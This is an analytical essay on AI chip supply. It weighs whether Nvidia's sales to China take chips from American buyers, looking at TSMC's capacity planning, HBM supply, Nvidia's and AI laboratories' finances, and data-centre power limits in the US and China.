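Jefferies and Kress could both be right, because Jefferies may have counted the orders Nvidia would lose while Kress counted what other customers would buy instead. If other customers are ready to buy all those chips, they have been waiting longer because Nvidia was also supplying data centres that serve Chinese companies. Kress had a reason to reassure investors, so the effect on revenue may not be exactly zero. Her reply is still much better evidence that those data centres took chips from other buyers than Nvidia's general denials are that they didn't.

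Supply for other buyers falls most directly when Chinese companies rent Blackwells and Rubins abroad. Each of those chips would otherwise go to another buyer, so the loss is one equally good chip, compared with the equivalent of 1.7 H200s for each H200 sold to China. At an average Blackwell price of about $46,000, Jefferies' spending estimate would equal roughly 1 million to 1.3 million chips, or fewer if it includes other equipment. If 75% of those chips went to American buyers instead, in line with the American share of AI computing power in general, they would get up to about 1 million.

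Nvidia's backlog protects it from lost sales only until supply catches up with demand. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* notes that Nvidia could eventually lose customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Once the backlog is gone, losing them would reduce Nvidia's sales, but selling to them would no longer make American buyers wait.

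## Whether more demand would make TSMC build more

Making new chips for China hurts American buyers most while suppliers can't expand. Chinese orders would probably add almost nothing to TSMC's capacity within a year, because factories take years to build and TSMC already has far more demand than it can meet. Steady orders over several years might lead TSMC to build some extra capacity, which could eventually ease the shortage for American buyers.

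### From a forecast to a working factory

When TSMC plans capacity, it starts with its customers' forecasts and compares them with its own estimate of how the whole market will grow. Chip designers such as Nvidia now discuss their needs with TSMC at least two or three years ahead, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

TSMC doesn't simply add up its customers' forecasts. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said he believes each customer but that "all the truth together is not a truth", which he attributed to ambitious chief executives. Rival chip designers may also be counting on orders from the same cloud companies.

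TSMC used to talk only to its direct customers, but it now questions the cloud companies too. Before setting the 2026 budget, Wei spent three or four months asking them for evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances. TSMC also sends teams to the United States to look at data centres and their power supplies, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). Wei wants to be sure that customers will install the chips rather than store them.

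TSMC then has to build the factory, install the equipment and raise output. Wei gives these times:

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Customer prepares a design for the process | 2 to 3 years |
| TSMC builds the factory | 2 to 3 years |
| Production rises to full volume | 1 to 2 years |

The first two steps can overlap, so full output comes about three to five years after TSMC decides to build. Installing the equipment takes much of that time. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by January 2026, but production will not start until the third quarter of 2027. Wei said the money TSMC spent in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. He expected the large increases in 2028 and 2029.

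TSMC can also get more wafers out of its existing factories, shift work between processes and convert 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. These methods are faster than building new factories, but TSMC says it already uses them as much as it can, so a Chinese order would free little extra capacity this way.

### Why TSMC may build less than its customers want

In January 2026, Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery that TSMC has good reasons to build too little. Nearly all of its costs are for factories and equipment, and it can't recover that money if customers disappear. If it builds too little, it misses some sales but passes the risk to the cloud companies, which miss the much larger revenue they could have earned with the chips.

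A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose a new factory would earn TSMC $10 billion if demand for AI lasts, and lose it $15 billion if demand fades. If p is the probability that demand lasts, TSMC expects to gain only when:

10p > 15(1 − p), so p > 0.6

Now suppose the cloud companies would earn another $50 billion from the chips. Counting everyone's profits, the factory is worth building when:

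60p > 15(1 − p), so p > 0.2

If p is 0.4, TSMC won't build the factory, although the companies together would gain from it.

Customers could change TSMC's decision by paying in advance or by promising to buy the wafers even if demand fades. They already make long commitments to other suppliers. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, says much of Google's 2026 spending goes on deposits for turbines it will need in 2028 and 2029. Higher wafer prices would also make TSMC more willing to build, but Wei has ruled out a four- or fivefold increase because his customers couldn't survive it.

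Thompson thinks only competition would make TSMC take on more risk. If Samsung or Intel could take its customers, TSMC would lose more than a few sales by building too little.

### What TSMC has spent

TSMC's spending on factories and equipment fits Thompson's account of how the shortage began:

| Year | Capital spending |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 and 2022 | $66 billion in total |
| 2023 | about $30 billion |
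| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 | $60 billion to $64 billion (budget) |
| 2027 | $75 billion to $90 billion (analysts' forecasts) |
| 2028 | $109 billion (JPMorgan's forecast) |

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a rush to build AI data centres, but TSMC's spending fell in each of the next two years. Factories it started then would be making chips now.

TSMC's spending has since risen faster than its managers expected. In October 2025 Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said in TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that a sudden large increase was unlikely in any one year. Three months later TSMC set a 2026 budget of $52 billion to $56 billion, and in July it raised this to $60 billion to $64 billion, about 50% more than it spent in 2025. SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI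 Investment Concerns* reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion for 2027 and UBS forecasts $90 billion, both above the average forecast of $75 billion. JPMorgan also expects $90 billion.

Capacity will grow more slowly than these figures suggest. Wei said TSMC raised the budget partly because equipment had become more expensive. 2 nm capacity also costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3 nm capacity.

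Capital spending has also grown only slightly faster than sales. It was about a third of revenue in 2024 and 2025, and will be about 35% in 2026 if TSMC meets its budget and sales forecast. So TSMC is investing more mainly because it is selling more, and only slightly because it is betting more on future demand. TSMC executive Wendell Huang said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that revenue should outgrow capital spending if the company does its job well.

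### TSMC's reply

On an October 2026 earnings call, Wei said that TSMC was making an all-out effort to expand and that the gap between supply and demand was still large, according to UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). TSMC has nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging factories in development, including 13 in Taiwan, according to Observer's (2026) report on the call. It used to build four or five at a time. Its capacity for 2 nm chips should more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

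The most unusual part of the plan is new capacity for 3 nm chips, which TSMC has made in volume since late 2022. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its original target, and concentrates on newer ones. In April, however, it announced three new 3 nm factories to meet demand for AI chips, and it has since added a fourth:

- Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027
- Arizona, in the third quarter of 2027
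- a second one in Tainan, in the first half of 2028
- Japan, in 2028

The first Tainan factory is due to start production only about a year after TSMC announced it, though TSMC had probably already begun work on the site. This suggests that TSMC can respond to demand in less than two years when it has a suitable building under construction, but it can't have many spare buildings at that stage.

In July TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, enough for at least four more factories. It gave no firm schedule, because the timing depends on the market and its customers. This lets TSMC show its customers that it plans to expand while keeping the option to slow down.

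Thompson and TSMC could both be right, but about different years. TSMC's caution in 2023 and 2024 helped cause today's shortage, but by late 2026 it may be building about as fast as its suppliers and builders allow. Its spending in the last quarter of 2026 will give some indication of whether it is. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Reaching even the bottom of its budget range would require another $19.4 billion in the last three months, 23% more than in its highest-spending quarter so far. If it falls well short, late equipment or slow construction would be a likely cause.

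### Limits on equipment

TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. This is only weak evidence that it could expand faster, because TSMC makes those plans with its equipment suppliers and may already have matched them to what the suppliers can deliver. In April Wei said that TSMC was trying to bring equipment deliveries forward and that supply was still very tight. In July he also mentioned a shortage of the machines that test finished chips.

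Dylan Patel expects ASML, a Dutch company, to become the main constraint on AI computing power by 2030. ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which TSMC, Samsung and Intel need and memory makers also use.

If Patel is right, even a chipmaker willing to take any risk couldn't expand faster than ASML delivers machines. A Chinese order might lead Samsung to buy another machine, but TSMC or a memory maker would then have to wait longer for one. Total production would rise only if ASML expanded too, and ASML runs the same risk of building for demand that later fades.

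ASML is expanding, though. On TSMC's July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst said ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028, which should help equip the factories TSMC is starting now. ASML could still become the main limit in 2030 if demand grows faster than its capacity, but nobody knows yet whether it will.

China could also slow TSMC's expansion by restricting rare-earth exports. Chipmaking equipment contains rare-earth materials, and China controls much of the supply. Observer cites a Reuters report that TSMC has begun looking for equipment that uses less of them in case Beijing imposes restrictions. If selling chips to China helped prevent this, it could protect TSMC's expansion even if the orders themselves didn't lead TSMC to build more.

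### Whether memory makers respond differently

More logic dies are of little use without more HBM to go with them. Memory makers have stronger reasons to expand than TSMC, because they raise their prices much more in a shortage. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with about 68% at TSMC.

Memory customers also seem more willing to share the risk of building factories. They have asked SK Hynix for contracts of more than five years, and Nvidia has signed multiyear contracts. A memory maker risks less by building a factory if the contract obliges the customer to pay.

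Over several years, extra demand would probably increase HBM capacity more than TSMC's capacity. But SK Hynix is sold out through 2029, so until then new Chinese orders would mostly compete with existing customers' orders for memory from factories that are already planned.

Memory makers have one faster option, which is to move production from ordinary memory to HBM. Phone and computer makers, rather than American AI companies, would then get less memory. But ordinary memory is also scarce and very profitable, so memory makers have little reason to switch for a Chinese order.

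More memory alone wouldn't be enough. If memory supply grew enough to cover half of an order but TSMC could expand enough to cover only a fifth, the rest of the logic dies would still have to come out of other buyers' supply.

### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

Nvidia could avoid TSMC's queue by having another company make its chips for China, but Wei says that switching chipmakers takes about five years, including learning the technology, testing designs and raising production. Nvidia would also have to redesign the H200 for a different process. The H200 is already ageing, so few buyers might want it by the time the new version was ready.

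Packaging is easier to move outside TSMC. In July Wei said that TSMC's packaging shortage was limiting its customers' growth, which suggests the shortage had eased less than CNAS described in May. He welcomed Intel's competing packaging method, EMIB, because chips that Intel packages can still use TSMC's wafers. Amkor already packages most of the H200s for China, so Chinese orders could support more packaging capacity outside TSMC fairly soon, though the chips would still use scarce memory.

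Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas, Terafab, could add capacity later. Musk aims to make a test chip in mid-2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, but admits the dates are very uncertain. TSMC has held early talks about working with the project, but insists on operating any factory it shared.

These rivals could also affect how much TSMC builds. In April Wei said that TSMC plans capacity to meet customers' demand, not in response to competitors. In July he said that it always considers competition, and in October he said that he didn't want to "leave food on the table for others", according to UDN. These remarks slightly support Thompson's view that competition makes TSMC build more. But Wei's customers were also asking for more chips over those months, so the larger budget doesn't prove it.

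### How large Chinese orders are for TSMC

Chinese orders look very different from TSMC's position than they do from Huawei's. The 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by December 2025 far exceed Huawei's yearly output, but they are a small order for TSMC. Suppose that it gets 50 usable H200 dies from each wafer and charges $20,000 per wafer:

2 million / 50 = 40,000 wafers

40,000 × $20,000 = $800 million

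That is less than half a percent of the roughly $176 billion TSMC expects to earn in 2026, and would hardly justify even part of a new factory.

Total Chinese demand is larger, because Chinese companies also rent newer chips abroad. Jefferies estimates that the November rule puts 10% to 14% of Nvidia's data-centre sales at risk. AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the AI work in data centres, bring in about a fifth of TSMC's revenue. Even if Nvidia designed all of them, that Chinese demand would be only 2% or 3% of TSMC's revenue. If all the chips used 3 nm or newer processes, it would be about 5% to 7% of TSMC's sales from those processes.

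Existing customers already want much more than that. In July a Deutsche Bank analyst suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer processes was 30% to 50% above supply, and asked whether the gap was even larger. Wei declined to give a number but called it "very big". TSMC is therefore already unwilling or unable to build enough to meet demand, and adding another group of customers wouldn't change that.

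TSMC's own plans also show that it didn't need direct sales to China to justify expanding. In October 2025, when Nvidia had almost no access to the Chinese market, Wei agreed that TSMC's AI business could still grow by 40% a year or more. In July 2026, when very few H200s had reached China, TSMC raised its budget for the year, though it may have been counting on Chinese companies that rented chips abroad.

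More recently, Nvidia responded to the November rule by saying it expects other buyers to take all the affected chips. If they do, Nvidia has no reason to order fewer wafers from TSMC, and restoring the sales blocked by the rule during the shortage wouldn't give it much reason to order more.

### Whether TSMC would build for customers it could lose

Building a new factory takes longer than most policies on chip sales to China have lasted. If TSMC had started a factory for Chinese customers in January 2025, it might still be unfinished, and the US and Chinese governments have each changed their rules more than once since then.

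During a shortage, TSMC would lose very little if the American or Chinese government stopped the sales, because it can make almost any customer's chips in the same factory. Nvidia has already shown that it will move H200 capacity to Rubin. If Chinese orders had led TSMC to build a factory before the sales stopped, American buyers could even gain, because the extra capacity could go to them.

Chinese customers would be most valuable to TSMC in a slump, when they could take capacity that American companies had given up and nobody else would buy. But TSMC can't rely on them for this, since the American or Chinese government could stop the sales at any time. It would probably give their forecasts less weight than those of American cloud companies, unless the Chinese customers paid in advance.

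### How much of an order new capacity would meet

The size of the supply response depends on what is holding TSMC back.

If TSMC's caution is the main limit, a rough rule is that it builds enough to meet a fixed share of the demand it believes in. That share is about 67% to 77% if demand is 30% to 50% above supply, but only 33% if demand is about three times supply, as Wei estimated in November 2025. TSMC would then add enough capacity to fill 33% to 77% of a Chinese order it fully believed in. If it counted only half of the order because of the political risk, it would add enough for about 17% to 38%.

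If machines and construction are the limit, TSMC can't expand further even if it wants to. Chinese orders would then raise production only if they led ASML and other suppliers to expand, and that expansion would take several years to produce more chips.

If demand falls, TSMC will have idle equipment and could meet nearly all of a Chinese order without building anything or taking wafers from other customers. Wei thinks demand will be strong until 2029 or 2030, but he isn't sure it won't dip before then.

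| What limits production | Supply response within one year | After three or more years of steady orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC's caution | 0% to 10% | 15% to 40% |
| Machines and construction | 0% to 5% | 0% to 20% |
| Weak demand | close to 100% | high at first, then lower as TSMC cuts its spending |

These figures are judgements. TSMC now seems to be between the first two cases, so a reasonable estimate is 0% to 10% within a year and 5% to 40% after three or more years, most likely about 20%. The figure could be higher if Chinese buyers paid in advance for several years of wafers. For a single large order, it would stay near the one-year estimate, because TSMC has no reason to build a factory for customers who may not order again.

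In the earlier example of 500,000 newly made H200s, American buyers lost 637,500 H100-equivalents when suppliers couldn't expand. If extra production offset 10% of that loss, they would still lose about 574,000, more than China could gain. If China bought the same number every year and extra production offset 20%, the annual American loss would be 510,000, almost exactly the most China could gain. At 40%, it would be about 382,000.

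## Whether money limits Nvidia and its customers

If Nvidia were short of money, revenue from selling chips to China would pay for research or factory capacity it couldn't otherwise afford. If American chip buyers were short of money, they would order less, and Nvidia could supply China without making them wait. Nvidia clearly has plenty of money. Its largest customers can still pay too, but several AI laboratories already rely on Nvidia's credit, and the chip shortage could end suddenly if they lost that credit.

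### Whether Nvidia is short of money

A company is capital-constrained if it has projects that would earn more than they cost but can't raise the money for them on reasonable terms. Such a company would probably postpone promising research, turn down parts that suppliers offered, pay high interest rates, and keep its cash instead of giving it to shareholders. A company that can't grow because its suppliers' factories are full has a different problem, which extra revenue doesn't solve.

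NVIDIA published its latest results on 17 November 2026, and a German market report, *NVIDIA* (2026), adds the cash flow:

| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | 115.8 |
| Net income | 65.3 |
| Free cash flow (cash left after running costs and equipment) | 43.8 |
| Share buybacks and dividends | 28.1 |
| All operating expenses, including research | 9.2 |
| Licensed Hopper sales to China | 2.4 |

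The Chinese sales add less to Nvidia's funds than their revenue suggests. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Colette Kress said that Hopper shipments were lowering the company's gross margin, which was then 75%. At a margin of 75% or less, $2.4 billion of sales leaves at most $1.8 billion after the cost of the chips, an amount Nvidia returns to its shareholders about every six days.

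Research spending doesn't follow revenue closely either. NVIDIA (2026) reported spending $7.1 billion on research in the quarter to July 2026, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier. Revenue rose by $49.5 billion over the same period, so research spending grew by less than 6 cents for each extra dollar of sales. At that rate, $2.4 billion from China would add about $130 million, which is less than two days of Nvidia's current research spending. The true increase may be smaller, because Nvidia might have raised its research spending just as much without the extra revenue.

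Nvidia can also borrow easily. In June it sold $25 billion of bonds, and investors offered to buy about $85 billion (Mealha, 2026, *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021*). That quarter it spent about $42 billion on buybacks, dividends and shares in other companies, almost twice its free cash flow. It could have avoided borrowing by buying back fewer of its own shares.

Nvidia's largest future bills are for supplies. Tom's Hardware reports that $203 billion of the company's $390 billion in supply commitments falls due in fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. These supplies are for chips that Nvidia expects to sell, so revenue should cover a bill that far exceeds its quarterly cash flow of $43.8 billion. Nvidia's forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 and $741 billion in fiscal 2028. At a gross margin of 72% to 73%, the chips and systems sold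 in fiscal 2028 would cost it $200 billion to $208 billion, which is close to the $203 billion due that year. The danger is that demand might fall and leave Nvidia with parts it can't use.

Kress has said that Nvidia might pay suppliers in advance to help them expand faster. This is probably the most direct way for Nvidia to turn money into more chips, since advance payments could make TSMC willing to build more capacity. But Nvidia had $57 billion in cash and marketable debt securities in July, so it doesn't need Chinese revenue to make these payments.

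### The larger market Huang described

Jensen Huang bases his case for selling to China on a much larger market than a few billion dollars of old chips. In May 2025 he told reporters that China would be a $50 billion opportunity in 2026 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), and he later told analysts that it would grow by 50% a year (Barchart). He said in an interview that selling there would "bring back revenues", taxes and American jobs (TechNode, 2025).

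Sales of $50 billion would equal about 12% of Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2027. If research spending kept growing by 6 cents per extra dollar of revenue, the sales would add about $3 billion a year to a research budget of roughly $28 billion, which is a meaningful increase. The federal budget could gain more, since a 25% charge on those sales would raise $12.5 billion.

But while Nvidia is short of chips, most of the $50 billion in Chinese sales that Huang described would replace sales to other customers. Nvidia expects 75% growth in fiscal 2028 without any Chinese data-centre sales. Selling to China would add revenue mainly from old stock and from capacity that would otherwise be idle, which is a much smaller market than $50 billion.

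Nvidia has also grown while relying less on China. China's share of its revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable (2025). Sales in China more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, but sales elsewhere grew much faster. Nvidia might still have gained from a larger Chinese business.

The best reply on Huang's behalf is that a large market can increase research even at a company with cash to spare. Designing a chip costs the same however many Nvidia sells, so some projects are worth doing only if it sells enough. Suppose a new design would cost $3 billion and add two-thirds of a cent of profit to each dollar of sales. On $424 billion of sales it would earn back $2.8 billion, so Nvidia would drop it even if it had the cash to pay for it. With another $50 billion of sales the design would earn almost $3.2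 billion, and Nvidia would go ahead.

This argument is sound, but a 12% larger market changes the decision only for projects that were already close to worthwhile. Market share could matter more, because customers who settle on Huawei's software may be impossible to win back at any price. Losing revenue would also hurt Huawei more than gaining the same amount would help Nvidia, because Huawei expected only $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. These are stronger arguments for selling than the claim that China pays for American research.

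### What the cloud companies and AI laboratories have promised to spend

In August Kress put capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. She also said the cloud industry's backlog, the services customers have ordered but not yet received, had passed $2 trillion. Amazon alone is adding 2 million Nvidia chips by mid-2028.

These companies are very profitable, but their spending has become too large to fund from profits alone. Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) reported in June that even the technology companies with the most cash were turning to investors to finance the build-out. Their orders now depend partly on lenders' confidence in AI. But borrowing doesn't mean they are short of capital, because a company that can borrow cheaply has no reason to wait until it has saved enough.

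The AI laboratories are in a weaker financial position. Kress said they were "growing faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". They have customers for more computing power than they can finance on their own, so they are capital-constrained in the sense defined above.

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing described by Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal 13 years of revenue at that rate. If revenue kept growing at that quarter's rate of 47%, they would equal less than three years of revenue by the autumn of 2027. Whether Anthropic can pay for its commitments therefore depends almost entirely on how long its growth lasts, and quarterly growth had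 already slowed from 144% in the second quarter.

OpenAI's existing and planned commitments cover about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Huang estimates that each gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $60 billion in total, of which $40 billion goes to Nvidia. At those prices, 12 gigawatts would cost about $720 billion, though some of that capacity may use older, cheaper equipment.

Some of the $2 trillion cloud backlog is probably promises by these same laboratories. If so, the cloud companies' orders are less secure than they appear from the total.

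### How Nvidia supports its own customers

Nvidia uses some of its spare money and credit to help customers buy its chips. It has invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI laboratories. Its stakes in other companies, including these laboratories, were worth a total of $109.7 billion in October, according to ANI's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). It is also working with six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, that plan to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

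The largest guarantee is for a site in Ohio, where OpenAI will lease nine buildings for 20 years. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) explains that each guarantee starts only when its building is ready, the first in fiscal 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. Nvidia has made similar promises to smaller cloud companies. It agrees to pay for part of a data centre's capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which reassures lenders, and takes a share of the rental income above a set minimum.

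Tunguz (2026), an investor's analysis, argues that Nvidia is in effect funding its buyers, because they took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45, and owed Nvidia $63 billion at the end of the quarter. Nvidia attributes the delay to longer payment terms for large orders from customers with good credit. Both accounts can be true, since letting a customer pay later is a kind of loan even if the customer has good credit.

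Kress expected critics to call the support for laboratories circular financing. She answered that the risk is limited because Nvidia's chips can go to another customer if a laboratory fails. This is convincing if one laboratory fails while others are waiting for chips, but if investors lost confidence in all of them at once, Nvidia would have to find new users for many chips when few people wanted them.

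For now, other buyers are waiting for chips, so if a laboratory can't raise the money for its order, a company that can will get the chips and none will be left over for China. American buyers' lack of money makes Chinese orders less harmful to them only if total orders from all buyers with funding fall below what suppliers can make.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The Nasdaq was slightly lower still on 4 December. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks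 to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the 5 November drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. This matters much more to companies that spend more than they earn than to Amazon or Microsoft, which don't lose cash when their shares fall. In August Huang expected two of the laboratories Nvidia had invested in to go public soon. If their valuations fall, each share the laboratories sell will pay for fewer chips.

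Start-ups also depend on investors who could quickly become more cautious. Kress said that venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI companies worldwide in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such money goes on computing power. That amounts to about $280 billion.

There is no sign so far that the fall has reduced orders. Twelve days after the November drop, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028. Tom's Hardware attributes the increase to both stronger demand and extra manufacturing capacity. Kress had an incentive to sound confident, and buyers tend to cut orders months after they start to worry. Still, Nvidia would have had little reason to raise its forecast if it expected cancellations.

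### If American demand fell below supply

The shortage may end more easily than the size of the queue suggests. In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in fiscal 2028, while its supply allowed growth of about 70%, later raised to 75%. If demand hasn't changed since then, customers want $200 of products for every $175 that Nvidia can supply, so a fall in demand of one eighth would end the shortage. The gap could be larger, because Huang said that unconstrained growth would be "a lot higher" than the forecast. It could be smaller if customers' forecasts add up to more than they will buy, as C.C. Wei of TSMC suspects.

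Kress expects laboratories that need Nvidia's financial support to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. Suppose that investors stop lending to them, Nvidia withdraws its support, and nobody takes over their orders. To keep the numbers comparable with the earlier examples, suppose also that Nvidia can make 23 million H100-equivalents a year, as Epoch AI estimates for 2026:

Demand outside China before: 23 million × 200 / 175 = 26.3 million

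Lost orders: 23 million / 4 = 5.75 million

Demand outside China after: 20.5 million, leaving capacity for about 2.5 million idle

China now orders 500,000 newly made H200s. Each uses parts that could have provided 1.7 H100-equivalents, so the order needs capacity for 850,000. All of it can come from idle capacity:

| | Shortage | After the laboratories lose their financing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's gain (H100-equivalents) | 500,000 | 500,000 |
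| American buyers' loss (H100-equivalents) | 637,500 | 0 |
| American supply relative to Chinese, before the sale | 19.6 times | 17.5 times |
| American supply relative to Chinese, after the sale | 12.0 times | 11.2 times |

The ratios use the same assumptions as the earlier example of 500,000 chips and compare only a year's supply from Nvidia and Huawei.

If Nvidia sells chips to China during a slump, American buyers lose nothing. But the American lead ends up smaller than it would after the same sale during a shortage, because American companies are buying fewer chips. A slump would therefore remove the objection of critics who mainly worry about supply for American companies. It would give people who care about the size of the American lead no new reason to approve the sale, and perhaps a reason to oppose it more strongly.

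The loss might not be exactly zero. If Nvidia had chips left over, it could cut prices until American buyers took more of them. A Chinese order would reduce the need to do so, and some American companies would miss the chance to buy at a lower price.

Chinese orders could also help keep suppliers investing. In the example, 500,000 H200s would use about a third of the idle capacity, and about 1.45 million would use all of it. If those orders stopped TSMC and the memory makers from cutting back, American buyers would have more chips when demand recovered. Extra orders might have helped in this way after 2022, when TSMC spent too little to prevent today's shortage.

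Two things weaken the argument. First, Nvidia has already promised to buy $203 billion of supplies in fiscal 2028, so its suppliers would be paid for a while even if demand fell. The commitments drop to $92 billion the following year, and Chinese orders would matter more from then on. Second, TSMC's capital spending was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though China provided 17% and then 13% of Nvidia's revenue in those years. But Nvidia was a much smaller company then, so its Chinese sales may have been too small to affect TSMC's spending.

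China might also cut back at the same time. Its AI companies have tighter budgets than the American ones, and investors who lost faith in OpenAI might lose faith in Alibaba too. The millions of unfilled Chinese orders for Nvidia chips suggest that demand could fall and still exceed what Washington and Beijing allow, but buyers placed those orders during a boom.

### Signs that buyers are running out of money

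Several measures would probably change before American demand fell below supply:

| Measure | What would suggest a slump | Recent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders | Cloud companies cancel or postpone purchases | Cloud backlog above $2 trillion in August; Nvidia's demand still above supply in November |
| Rental prices | Rents fall faster than the chips' age explains | H200 rents rose during 2025; Nvidia said in August that every cloud was using all its chips |
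| Borrowing costs | Lenders charge weaker companies much more, or refuse them | Nvidia borrowed easily in June; laboratories needed its support |
| Payments | Customers pay late, or lenders call on Nvidia's guarantees | Average payment time rose from 45 to 60 days by July; no payments on guarantees by November |

Rental prices should react first, because a company can stop renting chips by the hour almost immediately but orders new ones a year or more ahead. Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that idle chips were hard to find.

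The backlog is a slower and less reliable sign, because a contract stays in it until the customer cancels or fails to pay. Nvidia's own borrowing costs are also weak evidence about its customers, especially since its bond sale took place months before share prices fell. The rates that laboratories and small cloud companies pay to borrow without a guarantee would be far more useful. Their need for guarantees is already a warning about their credit, but most of the other evidence still points to a shortage of chips.

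## Whether electricity limits data centres in the United States and China

American companies can pay for more chips than Nvidia can make, but they also need powered data centres to put them in. If American sites lack electricity for more chips, then u, the share of forgone chips that American buyers could have installed, falls below 1, and the United States gives up less by selling to China. If China has spare electricity, it can use imported chips at once, and it is at less of a disadvantage when running Huawei's chips, which need more power for the same work.

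A shortage of electricity in the United States would weaken the objection that exports take chips from American buyers, as a slump in American demand would. It would not weaken the objection that exports shrink the American lead.

### Generation, connections, equipment and buildings

People who say that power is short can mean any of four things, and each can hold up a data centre by itself:

- Power stations have to generate enough electricity. New renewable projects generally take one to five years, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*.
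- The grid has to carry the electricity to the site. A new transmission line in an advanced economy can take four to eight years, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.
- The site needs transformers, cooling and backup generators. Waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years, and the United States imports many of its transformers, some of them from China.
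- Builders have to finish a building that can hold AI chips. Huawei's recent ones took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation.

A country can also have plenty of electricity over a year and still run short at certain hours. Wang Zesen, a researcher at a subsidiary of China's State Grid, told Global Neighbours that the core issue for a grid is how much power data centres draw at any given moment, not the total energy they use.

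### What Huawei gets from a megawatt

The best evidence on how Huawei's chips use power comes from satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. The chips can't be counted from space, so *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI (Cottier and Bye, 2026), starts with the cooling units on the roofs. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the size and number of the units indicate how much power the servers can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power, the power that reaches the servers. The site's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators are roughly consistent with this, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

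Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Based on Huawei's sales four months before each building opened, Cottier and Bye estimated that they held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

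The size of a country's largest sites doesn't show its total capacity, since Chinese companies spread their chips over many sites and rent others abroad. Site size matters most for training, which works best when the chips are close together.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the chips already running use 170 megawatts of IT power, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A building planned for early 2028 would hold the newer Ascend 950DT and add 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts each. Efficiency falls on this measure because the 950DT is slower than the 910C but seems to need slightly more power. The 950DT looks better for work that depends on memory speed, since it needs about 1.7 times as much power as an H200 for the same memory bandwidth, but 2.9 times as much for the same arithmetic.

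### Powering one million H100-equivalents

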